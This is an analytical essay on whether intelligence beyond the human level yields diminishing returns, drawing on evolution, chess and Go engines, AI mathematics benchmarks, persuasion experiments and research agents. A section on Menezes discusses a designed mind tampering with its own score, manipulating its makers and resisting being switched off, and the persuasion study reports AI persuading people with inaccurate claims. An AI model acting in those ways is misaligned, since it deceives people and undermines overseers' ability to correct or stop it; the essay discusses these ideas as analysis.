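Participants in one online debate about self-improving machines disagreed over what evolution's record implies. One pointed out that of the very large number of designs evolution has produced, only a few dozen species have developed much intelligence. He thought this suggested that high intelligence usually takes too many resources to be worthwhile. He added that a machine designed to make paperclips would make itself only as intelligent as was best for making paperclips. He called the evidence from evolution weak, since brains and computers are made of different materials, but thought the basic point sound.

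His opponent replied that evolution selected for successful reproduction, not for intelligence as such, whereas designers who want intelligence will pursue it directly. The opponent added that people can copy a better design almost indefinitely, however much effort it took to create. The first participant answered that nobody would build a machine simply to be as intelligent as possible, and that maximum intelligence would rarely be the best way to reach whatever goal the machine had.

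Each of them was partly right. Any machine with a goal other than intelligence has a best level of intelligence for that goal, and exceeding it would waste resources. But we learn from evolution what that level is for animals that have to grow and feed a brain in every generation. If a machine's design costs $1 billion and its owners run a million copies, the design costs only $1,000 per copy.

The opponent went too far in claiming that any machine designed to be intelligent must itself value intelligence. A clockmaker may value accuracy without making a clock that values anything.

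The rarity of intelligence is also a poor measure of how useful it is. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* calls humans probably the most successful mammal species ever, after a "geological blink of an eye". There are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. A trait can be rare because it usually fails, or because few species meet the conditions for it to evolve. Human intelligence may have needed the combination of hands, language and a rich diet before it became so useful. Klotz would point out that this success may not last, but "poor investment" is a strange description of intelligence given its success so far.

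### Would a designed mind give up its goals?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that superhuman intelligence can last only within an evolutionary process. He defines intelligence as the ability to maximise a *utility function*, a formula that scores each state of the world. Engineers choose the formula for a designed mind. An evolved mind has only the implicit goal of persisting, and feelings such as hunger and loneliness roughly guide it towards that goal.

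His example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three grid. A program has to put the tiles in order, and scores each arrangement S by the formula

u(S) = 100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n if they are not,

where n is the number of steps taken so far. The quickest solution in his example takes two steps and scores 98. Now suppose the program can also rewrite the formula so that every arrangement scores infinity. No score could be higher, so Menezes concludes that the program will rewrite the formula and never sort the tiles. He thinks that any designed superintelligence will eventually do something similar. By definition, he says, people cannot devise a protection that it could not defeat, whether by changing its own program or by manipulating its makers. Evolved minds escape this fate because selection removes those that stop trying to survive and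 reproduce.

His one qualification is that conscious beings may behave in ways that maximising a utility function cannot explain. He also reaches an uncomfortable conclusion about safety, that better protection keeps a designed superintelligence active for longer and so gives it more time to start an evolutionary process whose products would put their own survival first. So even on his account, a designed mind could become much more intelligent than people and do a great deal before it became inert.

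The main objection is that he has the program evaluate the change by the new formula, when it has to decide while it still has the old one. Under the old formula, rewriting the formula in one step and leaving the tiles out of order scores −1, while sorting them scores 98. If the program can predict both results and its goal is to put the tiles in order, it will sort them. Similarly, a parent may refuse heroin despite being sure it would feel wonderful, because taking it might make them stop looking after their children.

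Menezes would be right about a different kind of program, one that chooses whichever action will lead to the highest number on its own scoreboard, whatever has happened to the tiles. That program would have good reason to tamper with the scoreboard. His description allows for such a program, since he says the utility function belongs to both the agent and its environment. The danger is real for machines that learn to seek a reward signal, but evolved minds are not immune to it. In experiments that began in the 1950s, rats repeatedly pressed a lever that stimulated their own brains, and some did so instead of eating.

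Tampering with its score need not make a machine inert, either. If every state scores infinity, sorting the tiles scores the same as doing nothing, so the program has no reason to prefer either. If the scoreboard instead adds a large but finite number every second, the machine has a reason to keep itself running and to stop anyone from switching it off.

Greater intelligence also doesn't ensure that a mind can defeat every protection. A chess champion can't win from a hopeless position against a competent player, and a prisoner much cleverer than the guards may still be unable to get through the wall.

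Designed minds may also soon begin to evolve. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers futures in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organization but eliminates the kinds of being we care about. Selection can act on computer programs too, since they vary and people copy the successful ones. If a company had 100 superintelligent programs and 99 of them became inert, it would probably delete those and copy the one that still worked.

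## Is there a level beyond which more intelligence is useless?

Machines can avoid many of the constraints that stopped human intelligence from growing, but more intelligence would still be useless if there were nothing left for it to do. Some writers think intelligence stops being useful beyond the human level, or not far above it. Some of their arguments are about evolution, and others are about what thinking can achieve in any mind.

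### A ceiling on what evolution can produce

Miles's case for a limit at about the human level starts from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. The book lists eight occasions in four billion years on which living things changed how they store information and pass it on, including the move from RNA to DNA and the start of sexual reproduction. The eighth, human language, is unusual because it involves only one species. Miles concludes that human intelligence is the result of a jump, rather than the top end of a range that includes the apes.

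The rest of Miles's argument for his first ceiling on intelligence depends on group size. Clever animals are good at cheating one another, so he thinks they can cooperate only in small groups. Baboon groups reach a couple of hundred, and chimpanzee groups rarely exceed a hundred. He thinks complex reasoning needs writing, scholarship and a division of labour among far more individuals than that, so small groups keep intelligence low.

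Humans broke through the first ceiling when their brains became complex enough for shared ideas, which allowed thousands of strangers to cooperate. From then on culture held groups together, and Miles thinks this left natural selection with nothing to act on, so intelligence stopped rising. He expects any other intelligent species to stop at this second ceiling too, so aliens might have much better technology than ours but would have an average IQ of about 100.

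The last step is the weakest, because culture changes which traits selection favours but doesn't stop selection. People in large societies still have different numbers of children, and the ancient DNA and Icelandic studies described earlier suggest that selection kept changing genetic scores linked to intelligence and schooling long after people started farming. The first ceiling is doubtful too, since Dunbar's comparisons of primates linked larger brains to larger groups.

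Even if Miles is right about both ceilings, they limit only what selection can produce. On his account, every species stops short of an average IQ of 200 because its cleverer members stop having more offspring, not because extra intelligence would be useless to them. He worries that advanced artificial intelligence would be dangerous rather than pointless, because only one species in more than a billion has evolved what he regards as compassion.

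### A mind and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the artificial intelligence researcher François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use the eight arms, and a child who grows up without human company does not develop human intelligence. Chollet thinks our surroundings, not our brains, now hold us back. As evidence, he says that people with extremely high IQs don't have correspondingly extreme power over their circumstances.

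Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He accepts that every mind depends on its surroundings, but argues that this is as true of chimpanzees as of people, and people are still much more capable. People can even work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived.

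Yudkowsky also thinks the differences between people are too small to tell us much about larger ones. Someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would not have predicted that humans would build rockets. Everybody has nearly the same brain design, because sexual reproduction breaks up complicated new adaptations. If an adaptation needs ten parts, and half the population has each part, only about one person in 1,000 will have all ten. Even Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast.

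This is a good answer to the evidence from high IQs. Chollet is still right that intelligence is worth more in some surroundings than in others. His example is a gifted person 10,000 years ago, who would never have learned to read and would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words. But clever people have since changed those surroundings by inventing writing and schools, so the opportunities available today don't set a permanent limit.

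### How round is the ball?

Chollet's second argument depends on how he defines intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, a definition meant to allow fair comparisons between machines and people. If one person needs 100 games to become decent at chess and another needs 10,000, they end up with the same skill, but the first has learned more efficiently.

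Chollet argued in March 2026 that this efficiency has an upper bound, in posts quoted by the economist Noah Smith on the blog Noahpinion. He compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because once a ball is almost perfectly round, further improvement is marginal. He thinks clever individuals are close to this limit but have not reached it. Machines will also have more speed and memory, but he says people can mostly get these from tools.

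In his reply to the earlier essay, Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to explain what such a bound would mean. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time and each toss is independent. Someone who always bets on heads will be right 73% of the time, and nobody who knows only the earlier tosses can do better in the long run. A simple rule that counts heads and tails will soon find this bet, so any further intelligence is useless for this task.

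Now suppose the tosses repeat the sequence heads, tails, tails. Someone using the counting rule will bet on tails every time and be right on two tosses out of three. If they know no other rule, they might blame their errors on bad luck. A person who notices the pattern will be right every time.

So if people get something wrong a third of the time, the errors may be due to chance or to a pattern nobody has noticed, and we can't tell which from the error rate alone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think chance explains most of the errors in predicting elections and similar events. They expect that AI will not be meaningfully better at this than trained people.

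Smith finds Chollet's idea plausible for some abilities. The mathematician Terence Tao is far better than most people at mathematics but probably not at choosing a restaurant, and perhaps nobody could be far better at that. But Smith suspects that there are "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp but orderly enough for a machine to use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human conversation with little success, but language models learned to converse without such principles.

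In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell gives a reason why tools might not close this gap. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can think about only around seven at once, and so may miss a pattern that involves all of them. An extreme case is a light that is on only when an odd number of 500 switches are up. If the switches are set at random, someone who watched only 499 of them would find no connection with the light. Towell thinks protein folding is a real problem of this kind, since thousands of parts of a molecule can affect one another. Chollet could reply that the programs that predict protein shapes are tools too. But if their users can't follow how they reach an answer, more of the thinking happens in the tool than in the person.

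A simpler problem with using Chollet's argument against superintelligence is that he counts speed and memory separately from intelligence, while both count towards superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Even if people already learned from experience as efficiently as possible, a machine that thought a million times as fast and remembered everything it read could still be extremely useful.

### Too clever to help in time

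*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, makes a different case against expecting too much from superintelligence. Like Kelly, it treats intelligence as many separate abilities, and adds that an extra ability can do harm if it produces more information than its owner has time to sort through.

According to the chapter, a mind with the greatest possible ability of every kind would need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change might come too late. A useful mind would have to be more limited and able to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the problem.

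But ignoring irrelevant information is an ability, and so is recognising when a rough answer now is better than a perfect one much later. A mind without these abilities would not have the greatest possible ability of every kind. The example is a good warning against building a machine with enormous computing power and poor judgement, but it doesn't show that a mind can have too much intelligence.

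The chapter concludes only that we shouldn't take large risks now, such as making climate change worse to power data centres, in the hope that the benefits of a future machine will outweigh the harm. This could be a bad bet even if superintelligence would be useful, and the chapter accepts that a moderately superhuman machine might find a cheap remedy for climate change.

### Forecasts, searches and waiting

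There are firmer reasons to expect diminishing returns from thinking. The first is *chaos*, in which tiny differences in the present lead to large differences later. Suppose a forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and errors in the forecast double every two days. After 12 days the error will be 6.4 degrees, and the forecast will be nearly worthless. If the measurements were 1,000 times as precise, the error would take about 20 days longer to reach 6.4 degrees, because errors grow about 1,000-fold in ten doublings. Making the measurements another 1,000 times as precise would add only about 20 more days.

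Real weather may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the one before, and no improvement could extend it beyond a few weeks. A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't work out details that nobody has measured.

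But people can often get what they want without a long forecast. One reader of Noahpinion pointed out that engineers control many systems by responding quickly to small deviations. If errors double every two days, they grow by only about 41% between daily corrections. A driver in a gusty wind can keep the car straight by adjusting the steering, without predicting each gust.

The second limit is the number of possibilities, which also slows the chess machine described earlier. Suppose a charity has to decide which projects to fund, with a yes or no for each. Every extra project doubles the number of combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second can handle 30 projects in about a second. A computer a million times as fast can handle 50 in the same time, only 20 more. For 100 projects, the faster computer would need about 40 million years.

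A better method can do far more than a faster computer. Suppose each project costs a whole number of thousands of pounds and the charity has £1 million. The computer can go through the projects one at a time, keeping a table of the most good the charity can do with each possible sum from zero to £1 million, in steps of £1,000. With 100 projects this takes about 100,000 small calculations, which a cheap laptop can do in a fraction of a second, and the answer is still guaranteed to be the best.

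This method works because there are only about a thousand possible sums, but many problems have no such structure. Most computer scientists believe that, for a large class of problems, no method is fast in every case. The worst cases may be rare in practice, though. In 2006, mathematicians proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip-making problem, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. They did it by ruling out almost all the routes without checking each one.

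The third limit is waiting. If developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, scientists who thought 1,000 times as fast could do the thinking in about 18 hours, but the drug would still take just over eight years. Clifford Sosin, another writer whom Smith quotes, argues more generally that better reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but does not produce new facts.

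Intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 barrels of wine is poisoned and a test for the poison takes a week. The laboratory can run ten tests at a time, so testing each barrel separately could take 100 weeks. A cleverer chemist would number the barrels from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits. The first test would use a mixture of wine from every barrel whose first digit is 1, the second a mixture from every barrel whose second digit is 1, and so on. A positive result means 1 and a negative result means 0, so the ten results give the number of the poisoned barrel after one week, and even a perfect mind could not find it sooner with this test.

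These three limits affect the value of further improvement differently:

| Improvement | If 1,000 times as good | If 1,000,000 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| More precise measurements for a forecast | 20 more days | 40 more days |
| A faster computer for the charity's search, with the same method | 10 more projects | 20 more projects |
| Faster thinking about the drug | 1.998 years saved | 2.000 years saved |

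In the first two rows, each thousandfold improvement adds as much as the one before, much like the logarithmic curve described earlier. In the third row, almost all the benefit comes from the first thousandfold improvement, as in the curve that levels off. Lorenz's argument suggests that real weather resembles the third row.

### Persuasion and physical work

Persuading other people also takes time. A machine that could hold a million conversations at once would need 25 hours to talk to 50 million voters for half an hour each, while a person who never slept would need about 2,850 years. But each voter would still spend half an hour listening, might need months to think it over, and couldn't vote until election day.

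*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* gives this kind of difficulty as a reason to doubt that superintelligence could solve climate change. Countries and companies have to act against their short-term interests, and a solution must be morally acceptable to them as well as effective. Another reader of Noahpinion distinguishes not knowing how to coordinate from having a reason to leave the work to others. More intelligence clearly helps with the first problem, and it can sometimes help with the second, because people can design agreements that change the incentives. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with those that hadn't.

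*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive web page, summarises five limits on the usefulness of intelligence from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Experiments take time, some problems need new data, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist change, and physical laws are fixed. Amodei asks how much being cleverer helps with a particular task when everything else stays the same.

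The economists' version of this idea is *intelligence saturation*. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models an economy in which artificial intelligence can grow much faster than physical capital and labour. Penn Today reports that, in this model, extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller benefits if the physical inputs stay constant.

A simpler formula than theirs shows how this can happen. Let I be the amount of intelligence in an economy and P the amount of physical equipment, and let output be 2/(1/I + 1/P). If both are 1, output is 1. Increasing I to 10 raises output to 1.82, and increasing I to 1,000 raises output only to 1.998. Output stays below 2 as long as P is 1, but doubling P raises that limit to 4.

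This kind of ceiling therefore depends on how much equipment there is, and intelligence can help people build more. Smith expects people to add robots and data centres for this reason. A reader objected that equipment wears out and also has diminishing returns, so nobody keeps adding to it forever. Smith agreed, and said he expects far more machines per person, but not an unlimited number.

### Diminishing and vanishing returns

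The computer scientist Toby Walsh claimed in 2016 that a machine might improve itself infinitely many times while its total improvement stayed bounded. If the first improvement adds 1 unit of intelligence, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total never reaches 2. Progress in this example never stops, although people sometimes treat diminishing returns as proof that it must.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that other shrinking series have no limit. His example is

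1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + ...

In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, each term is smaller than the last, but the total eventually passes any number you choose. Diminishing returns therefore don't have to lead to a ceiling, though progress could still be slow. The total passes 10 after 12,367 terms and 20 only after about 272 million. At one improvement a second, reaching 20 would take more than eight years, and reaching 100 would take far longer than the age of the universe.

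A series with a ceiling can also be more useful than one without. If a machine's intelligence could never exceed a million times the human level, its returns would eventually vanish, but only after it had become immensely more capable than us. Yudkowsky compares ignoring this to thinking a supernova is harmless because it isn't infinitely hot.

The practical question is therefore how much an extra unit of thinking achieves at the level we are interested in. Yudkowsky discusses this question in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a 2013 paper on what a mind gains by investing in better thinking. He summarises one conclusion in MIRI's reply to Chollet. Brains grew over the last few million years of human evolution, so he infers that a given increase in brain size had become more valuable, probably because the brain's "software" was improving.

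Brain growth alone can't establish this, because richer food probably also made large brains easier to support. In the earlier logarithmic model, a trait triples in size if the burden of supporting each unit falls to a third, even if the trait is no more useful than before.

The history of science is better evidence for diminishing returns. Chollet says that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the later period had many more physicists. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been steady rather than accelerating. He blames badly run institutions and says a single mind wouldn't have this problem, but he gives little evidence for either claim. Another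 possibility is that the easiest discoveries came first.

Each researcher now seems to add less than before, but chips kept improving steadily as research effort grew rapidly. We would expect this if the benefit of research were logarithmic. If the benefit had levelled off, progress would have nearly stopped no matter how many researchers joined.

### When a small lead is enough

Small gains in ability can matter a great deal in a contest. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game against an opponent has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 games, and a more than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Companies that compete for thousands of customers, or traders who make thousands of deals, are in a similar position.

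Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, faced thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Kasparov won, although he was only a little better at chess than the best of his opponents. This is just one game, but it suggests that a group can't always make up for an opponent's greater ability by adding members.

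Even in contests, more intelligence can stop being useful beyond some level. Anyone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly can get at least a draw, even against a superintelligence. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers solved in 2007 by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A player who already plays perfectly gains nothing by becoming cleverer. Luck can have a similar effect, since intelligence doesn't help anyone predict a fair coin toss.

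If rivals all become more intelligent, they may end up no better off, just as deer gain no advantage over each other if they all grow larger antlers. But if two armies both acquire much better planners, neither can safely give them up, so the extra intelligence remains useful to each side.

### Useless for what?

Extra intelligence is completely useless only for certain tasks. It can't improve perfect play at checkers, and it can't solve a problem that mathematicians have proved unsolvable. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop running. Yampolskiy points out that a mind doesn't have to solve such problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

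More often, extra intelligence helps with a particular purpose, but not enough to justify its price. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a story about airliners from a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. When Boeing began to develop the 747 in about 1965, airliners had been getting faster and larger for years, and many people expected them to keep getting faster. Boeing's main project at the time was a supersonic airliner.

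Boeing cancelled that aircraft in 1971. Concorde, its European rival, crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time, but it used so much fuel that few people could afford a ticket. It made its last flight in 2003, and today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. Passengers would still find higher speed useful, but most prefer a cheaper seat. Similarly, people who want help with a shopping list may stop paying for more intelligence long before a company looking for a new drug does.

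## What have machines that surpass people shown?

Machines already outperform the best people at some tasks, so we can check whether their ability stopped improving, or stopped being useful, near the human level. If a machine beats everyone at a task, the human level isn't the ceiling there. This doesn't show what a mind superior in every field could do, because a machine may be far ahead at one task and behind at another. For example, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had a record score of 170 for mathematics in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, but it scored 164 for software engineering, below the 167 of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1.

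A machine's extra ability sometimes helps less than people expected. Organisations that use the machine may be slow to change, the machine may lack another ability the job requires, or people may not need more of what it produces. Only the last of these reasons would support the idea of a natural scale.

### Chess and Go

A chess player's Elo rating depends on their results and their opponents' ratings. An average club player has about 1,500 points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that the best chess programs rose from about 1,500 in the mid-1960s to about 3,200 in 2011, in a "strikingly linear" trend. Their improvement did not slow down when they passed the human champions.

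By 2021 the chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3,547, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). That was 665 points above the highest rating any person had reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. At his best, Carlsen would score about two points in 100 games against it. The gap is only approximate, because programs now earn their ratings almost entirely against one another. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists ratings of about 4,100 for the best programs at a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, but we can't compare those with Carlsen's rating for the same reason.

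Thompson and colleagues also found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. At that rate, a millionfold increase would add about 1,450 points in chess, slightly more than the difference between an average club player and Carlsen. A machine that much faster may look only four to eight moves further ahead, but those extra moves seem to make it a much stronger player.

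Chess software and computer hardware improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power. But they cite a study suggesting that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994, so software may have contributed more than the remaining 12%.

The best programs now benefit less from extra speed. When Stockfish 14 played against copies of itself in 2021, doubling its thinking time from one second a move to two added 38 points, while doubling it from eight seconds to sixteen added 24. Fruit, a much weaker program, gained 121 and 112 points from the same changes. Blass puts the gain for today's best programs at almost zero in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, on a computer chess forum.

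Draws are probably part of the reason. Most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it, so a program that rarely makes mistakes has little left to gain. The best programs still differ in strength, however. Schröder (2026) reports in *Diary STC rating list* that the January 2026 version of Stockfish won 8,937 games against other programs, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Chess probably has a ceiling, as checkers does, but it is hundreds of rating points above the best human.

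Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

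People learned from these machines. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. Move quality had changed little for decades but improved after AlphaGo, and players tried more new moves. But stronger programs don't help everyone equally. A club player who wants to know where a game went wrong would probably get much the same answer from a 2011 program as from today's best.

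Outside games, computing far beyond what people can do by hand has had clearer practical value. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with three-day temperature forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate. At the oil company BP, it was associated with a 43-percentage-point rise in the share of wells that found oil, after allowing for easy sites becoming scarcer. The oil trend can't continue for many more tenfold increases, since the share can't exceed 100%.

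### Open problems in mathematics

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test based on 68 that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a leading journal.

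In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no human help. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra also solved a third, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the attempt cost $405.

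The third problem dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

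Astra solved more problems in less systematic attempts with larger budgets, bringing its total to five of the 68. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone. Many of these were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs.

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce their successes with open problems but not their failures. Bloom chose his list before OpenAI's release, so we at least know how many problems on the list remain unsolved. But the count of 17 doesn't reflect how much each solution cost or how much people helped, and it can't be compared with the models' scores on the test.

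These machines have achieved more than mathematicians had on some important problems, though mathematicians might have done as well with more effort. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls earlier results of this kind an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Neither people nor machines had solved the 51 problems still open in October. Nobody has given a group of mathematicians the same problems and the same 72 hours, so the test can't rank people against machines overall.

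It is too early to say how useful the results will be. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions hopes of faster discoveries in medicine and engineering. Adamczewski and Bloom expect the effect on mathematics to depend on experts understanding the new proofs, which they have only begun to do. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without helping anyone understand it. An earlier AI proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but people needed 1.2 million lines to write it in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. If proofs arrive faster than experts can study them, additional proofs will bring less benefit until people or machines get better at explaining them.

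The test also doesn't measure the ability to find good questions, so a machine could solve all 68 problems and still be poor at choosing new ones. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, deciding what to prove is often much harder than proving it.

### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading language models with several kinds of human persuader. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

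The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
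| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the two experiments with debaters, no individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The debaters' gain was too small to distinguish from chance, although Go players had improved by studying machines that played better than they did.

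The machine's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The kinds of persuader that made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. A machine can therefore greatly outperform people by working faster, without having better arguments.

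In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. This benefits the charity, but whether persuasion helps anyone else depends on what people are persuaded to do. Two political campaigns with equally persuasive machines might largely cancel each other out, as rival deer do when both grow larger antlers.

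The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them five to ten months later. By then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, so a friend or a face-to-face canvasser might do better.

### More code, little more software

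In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied a case where a large gain in output seems to have brought a much smaller practical benefit. They followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool, including agents that work without supervision, recorded 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions. The developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have been about to become busier anyway. That would exaggerate AI's effect, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gains shrank from code changes to projects to releases.

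Demirer and colleagues think that human work at the later stages, such as checking code, held back the gains. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. We can see what this implies by adapting the earlier formula for intelligence and equipment. Let A be the AI's contribution and H the human contribution, and let output be

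(2 / (1/A³ + 1/H³))^(1/3),

which has an elasticity of 0.25. If both contributions start at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 10 increases output to about 1.26, and no further increase in A can raise it much above that. Demirer and colleagues' own model has several stages, but the principle is the same.

Slow institutions can explain part of this. If a company still has the same few people checking every change, faster coding will only lengthen their queue. AI's missing abilities may matter too. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, quotes Demirer as saying that people still have to do some of the technical work because AI isn't good at it. Companies could help distinguish these explanations by giving some teams more reviewers and others better checking tools, then comparing how much software each team released.

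A lack of need is harder to rule out. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four online marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The apps may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to find them. People also have limited time for apps, so even a good new one may mainly take users from another. But total use doesn't fully measure value, since an app that does a job in one minute instead of ten is better for its users. The study also left out most software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

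### Agents that do research

Missing abilities are easier to identify in scientific research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two then unpublished papers on machine learning. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model is meant for. An agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

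The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. In the second paper, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect changed data. When those failed, it concluded that no similar method would work. The author who graded the paper called this conclusion a "huge leap".

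More time or money probably wouldn't have helped much. Both agents used less than half of their budget for the model. One agent planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications to their claims instead of designing better experiments.

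The study covered only two papers. The graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found nearly all the same problems. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

The agents ran experiments quickly and skillfully but were much worse than the human researchers at judging which experiments were worth running. Their disappointing results can't be due to a lack of need, since the original researchers had thought the questions worth months of their own time. Slow institutions don't explain the results either, because the agents worked almost entirely on their own. Better judgment would have helped them, so their failures are no evidence that intelligence beyond the human level would be useless.
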